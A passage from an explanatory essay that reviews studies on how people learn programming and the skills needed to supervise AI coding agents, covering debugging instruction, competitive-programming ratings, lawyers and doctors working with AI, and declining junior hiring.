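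One group received no instruction, one received abstract guidelines, and one received concrete steps that would fit any program. The fourth received concrete steps and details of how they applied to the code.

| | Steps with details from the code | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after one session | 80% | 20% to 44% |
| Time after one session | 13 minutes | 27 to 31 minutes |

After four weekly sessions and a three-week break, the fourth group still found the error 80% of the time, taking about 14 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that this group did significantly better than every other group, and suspect that abstract guidelines can hinder beginners. If so, a general procedure for diagnosing errors, like the one for the session bug, is best taught with a worked example.

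The groups had only about 11 students each, so a single student changes a result by about nine percentage points. The researchers also wrote instructions for each program, so part of the advantage may have come from help with that program rather than from a skill students could use elsewhere. The students knew that exactly one statement was wrong, which reviewers of an agent's code never know, and they didn't have to fix it. Still, the experiment suggests that a few hours of well-designed teaching can make a lasting difference.

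### What contests without AI reveal

Competitive programming lets researchers compare what people do when AI is available with what they can do without it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where people practice on programming puzzles and compete for a chess-style rating, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing stops them from using AI on the site. Yao linked 2,480 of these users to the finals of two supervised contests without AI, the ICPC for university teams and the IOI for school students.

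The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably produce in someone's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure.

Among users with no link to the finals, those with more of this pattern improved less, by about 18 rating points per standard deviation, or 6% of the average gain. Among the finalists, there was no clear link between the pattern and improvement. Yao also looked at ICPC finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared. Those whose practice had shifted more toward the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.12 more per standard deviation against an average of 4.8, though this could be chance (p = 0.055).

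Yao suggests that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practice more effectively, and that their records on the site look alike. Qualifying rounds without AI would filter out the people who skipped the practice. This explanation fits the results, but several findings weaken it. The change in practice didn't coincide with the release of the AI tools, and it was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was weak. Finalists also have coaches and teammates. When Yao included less active users, finalists who showed more of the pattern improved less too.

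The study therefore supports testing people without AI more strongly than it shows how AI affects learning. An MIT committee that Yao cites concludes that students could use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits it. Such an exam shows what students can do alone, but it doesn't teach them the skills they lack.

### Does directing agents require programming experience?

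Anthropic linked expertise to success in Claude Code sessions, but it judged expertise by how people handled the task, not by whether they could program. Suproteem Sarkar's *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), a study of people who use the code editor Cursor, found that developers with more work experience accepted the agent's code more often.

More experienced workers may have given better instructions, but they may also have had different tasks, known their company's code better or been quicker to trust the agent. Accepted code can still be wrong. Sarkar's data show how acceptance varies with experience, but they can't separate the effect of programming skill from that of everything else that changes over years at work.

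Yao summarizes a three-month randomized experiment with patent lawyers that is more informative about experience in general. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the comparison group. This suggests that experience helps people learn from AI's work, and that some beginners learn from it too.

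Supervising agents requires some knowledge that has nothing to do with programming, as with Destefanis's session bug. An accountant who has never programmed would notice, perhaps sooner than a programmer, that the totals in the web shop's CSV export leave out tax. But the accountant probably wouldn't notice that the wrong people can download the file. Programming experience probably matters most for errors that don't show up when the program is used normally.

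### Unaided first or agents from the start

The best argument for learning to program unaided first is that supervisors need skills they can hardly acquire by supervising, as Bainbridge warned and the Trio experiment suggests. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) suggests that people practise some of these skills less when they use AI. Its 48 survey respondents said that with AI they used a debugger less and broke problems into parts less often. People need both skills to direct an agent and find out why it failed.

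Respondents with at least five years of experience reported larger changes than those with less. Mali and colleagues had only 14 respondents in the less experienced group, 12 of whom had programmed without AI for two years at most. Beginners may therefore lose as much practice as others without noticing, because they have done little work without AI to compare with. Starting without AI would give them that comparison, and they would get the practice before becoming reluctant to work without AI, as many developers in METR's second experiment were.

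Early training may not be enough, though, because people who learned a skill by hand evidently don't always keep it. In a medical study that Yao cites, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

The argument for having students work with agents from the start is that specifying tasks and reviewing results also take practice. Students who use an agent can discover in the first week what a vague request leads to. They would learn little about unclear requirements by spending two years writing small programs from complete instructions. Agents also let beginners build something they care about, which may keep them interested.

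Some evidence suggests that early use doesn't have to harm learning. Xing and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which an AI code generator helped novices write programs without making them worse at changing code by hand. The results from the Middlebury experiment and the math tutor that gave hints are consistent with this. Yao describes a study that found training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But people playing against a chess computer still choose their own moves, while a coding agent can do the whole exercise.

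None of these studies compares starting with agents and starting without them over a whole degree. A university could do so by randomly assigning new students to one or the other. After two years, all the students would review the same faulty changes, once with an agent and once without. The existing evidence favors regular work in which AI doesn't supply the answer, but it doesn't show that students have to do all of this work before they start using agents. For example, a student might work alone on a failing program for 20 minutes, write down a suspected cause and then ask an agent.

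### Fewer first jobs

Programmers have long learned much of their trade in their first job. Hilton told IBM Think that AI may now draft the code for simple tasks that used to serve as an apprenticeship, and that junior engineers spend more of their time assessing and correcting code. This could train them well to supervise agents if an experienced colleague checks their reviews, but a company with many changes waiting for review may not spare anyone to do that.

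There may also be fewer such jobs. In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Remote work could account for some of this gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and employers may hesitate to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person. Comparing office and remote jobs that are equally exposed to AI would help separate the effect of remote work from that of AI.

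The supply of future supervisors depends more on how many beginners are hired than on why that number changes. Suppose a company hires ten beginners a year, and three of each ten become senior reviewers there after six years. If it cuts hiring to four a year, it can expect about one reviewer from each group. The shortage won't appear until the sixth year, and if the company then goes back to hiring ten, the additional reviewers will take another six years to develop.
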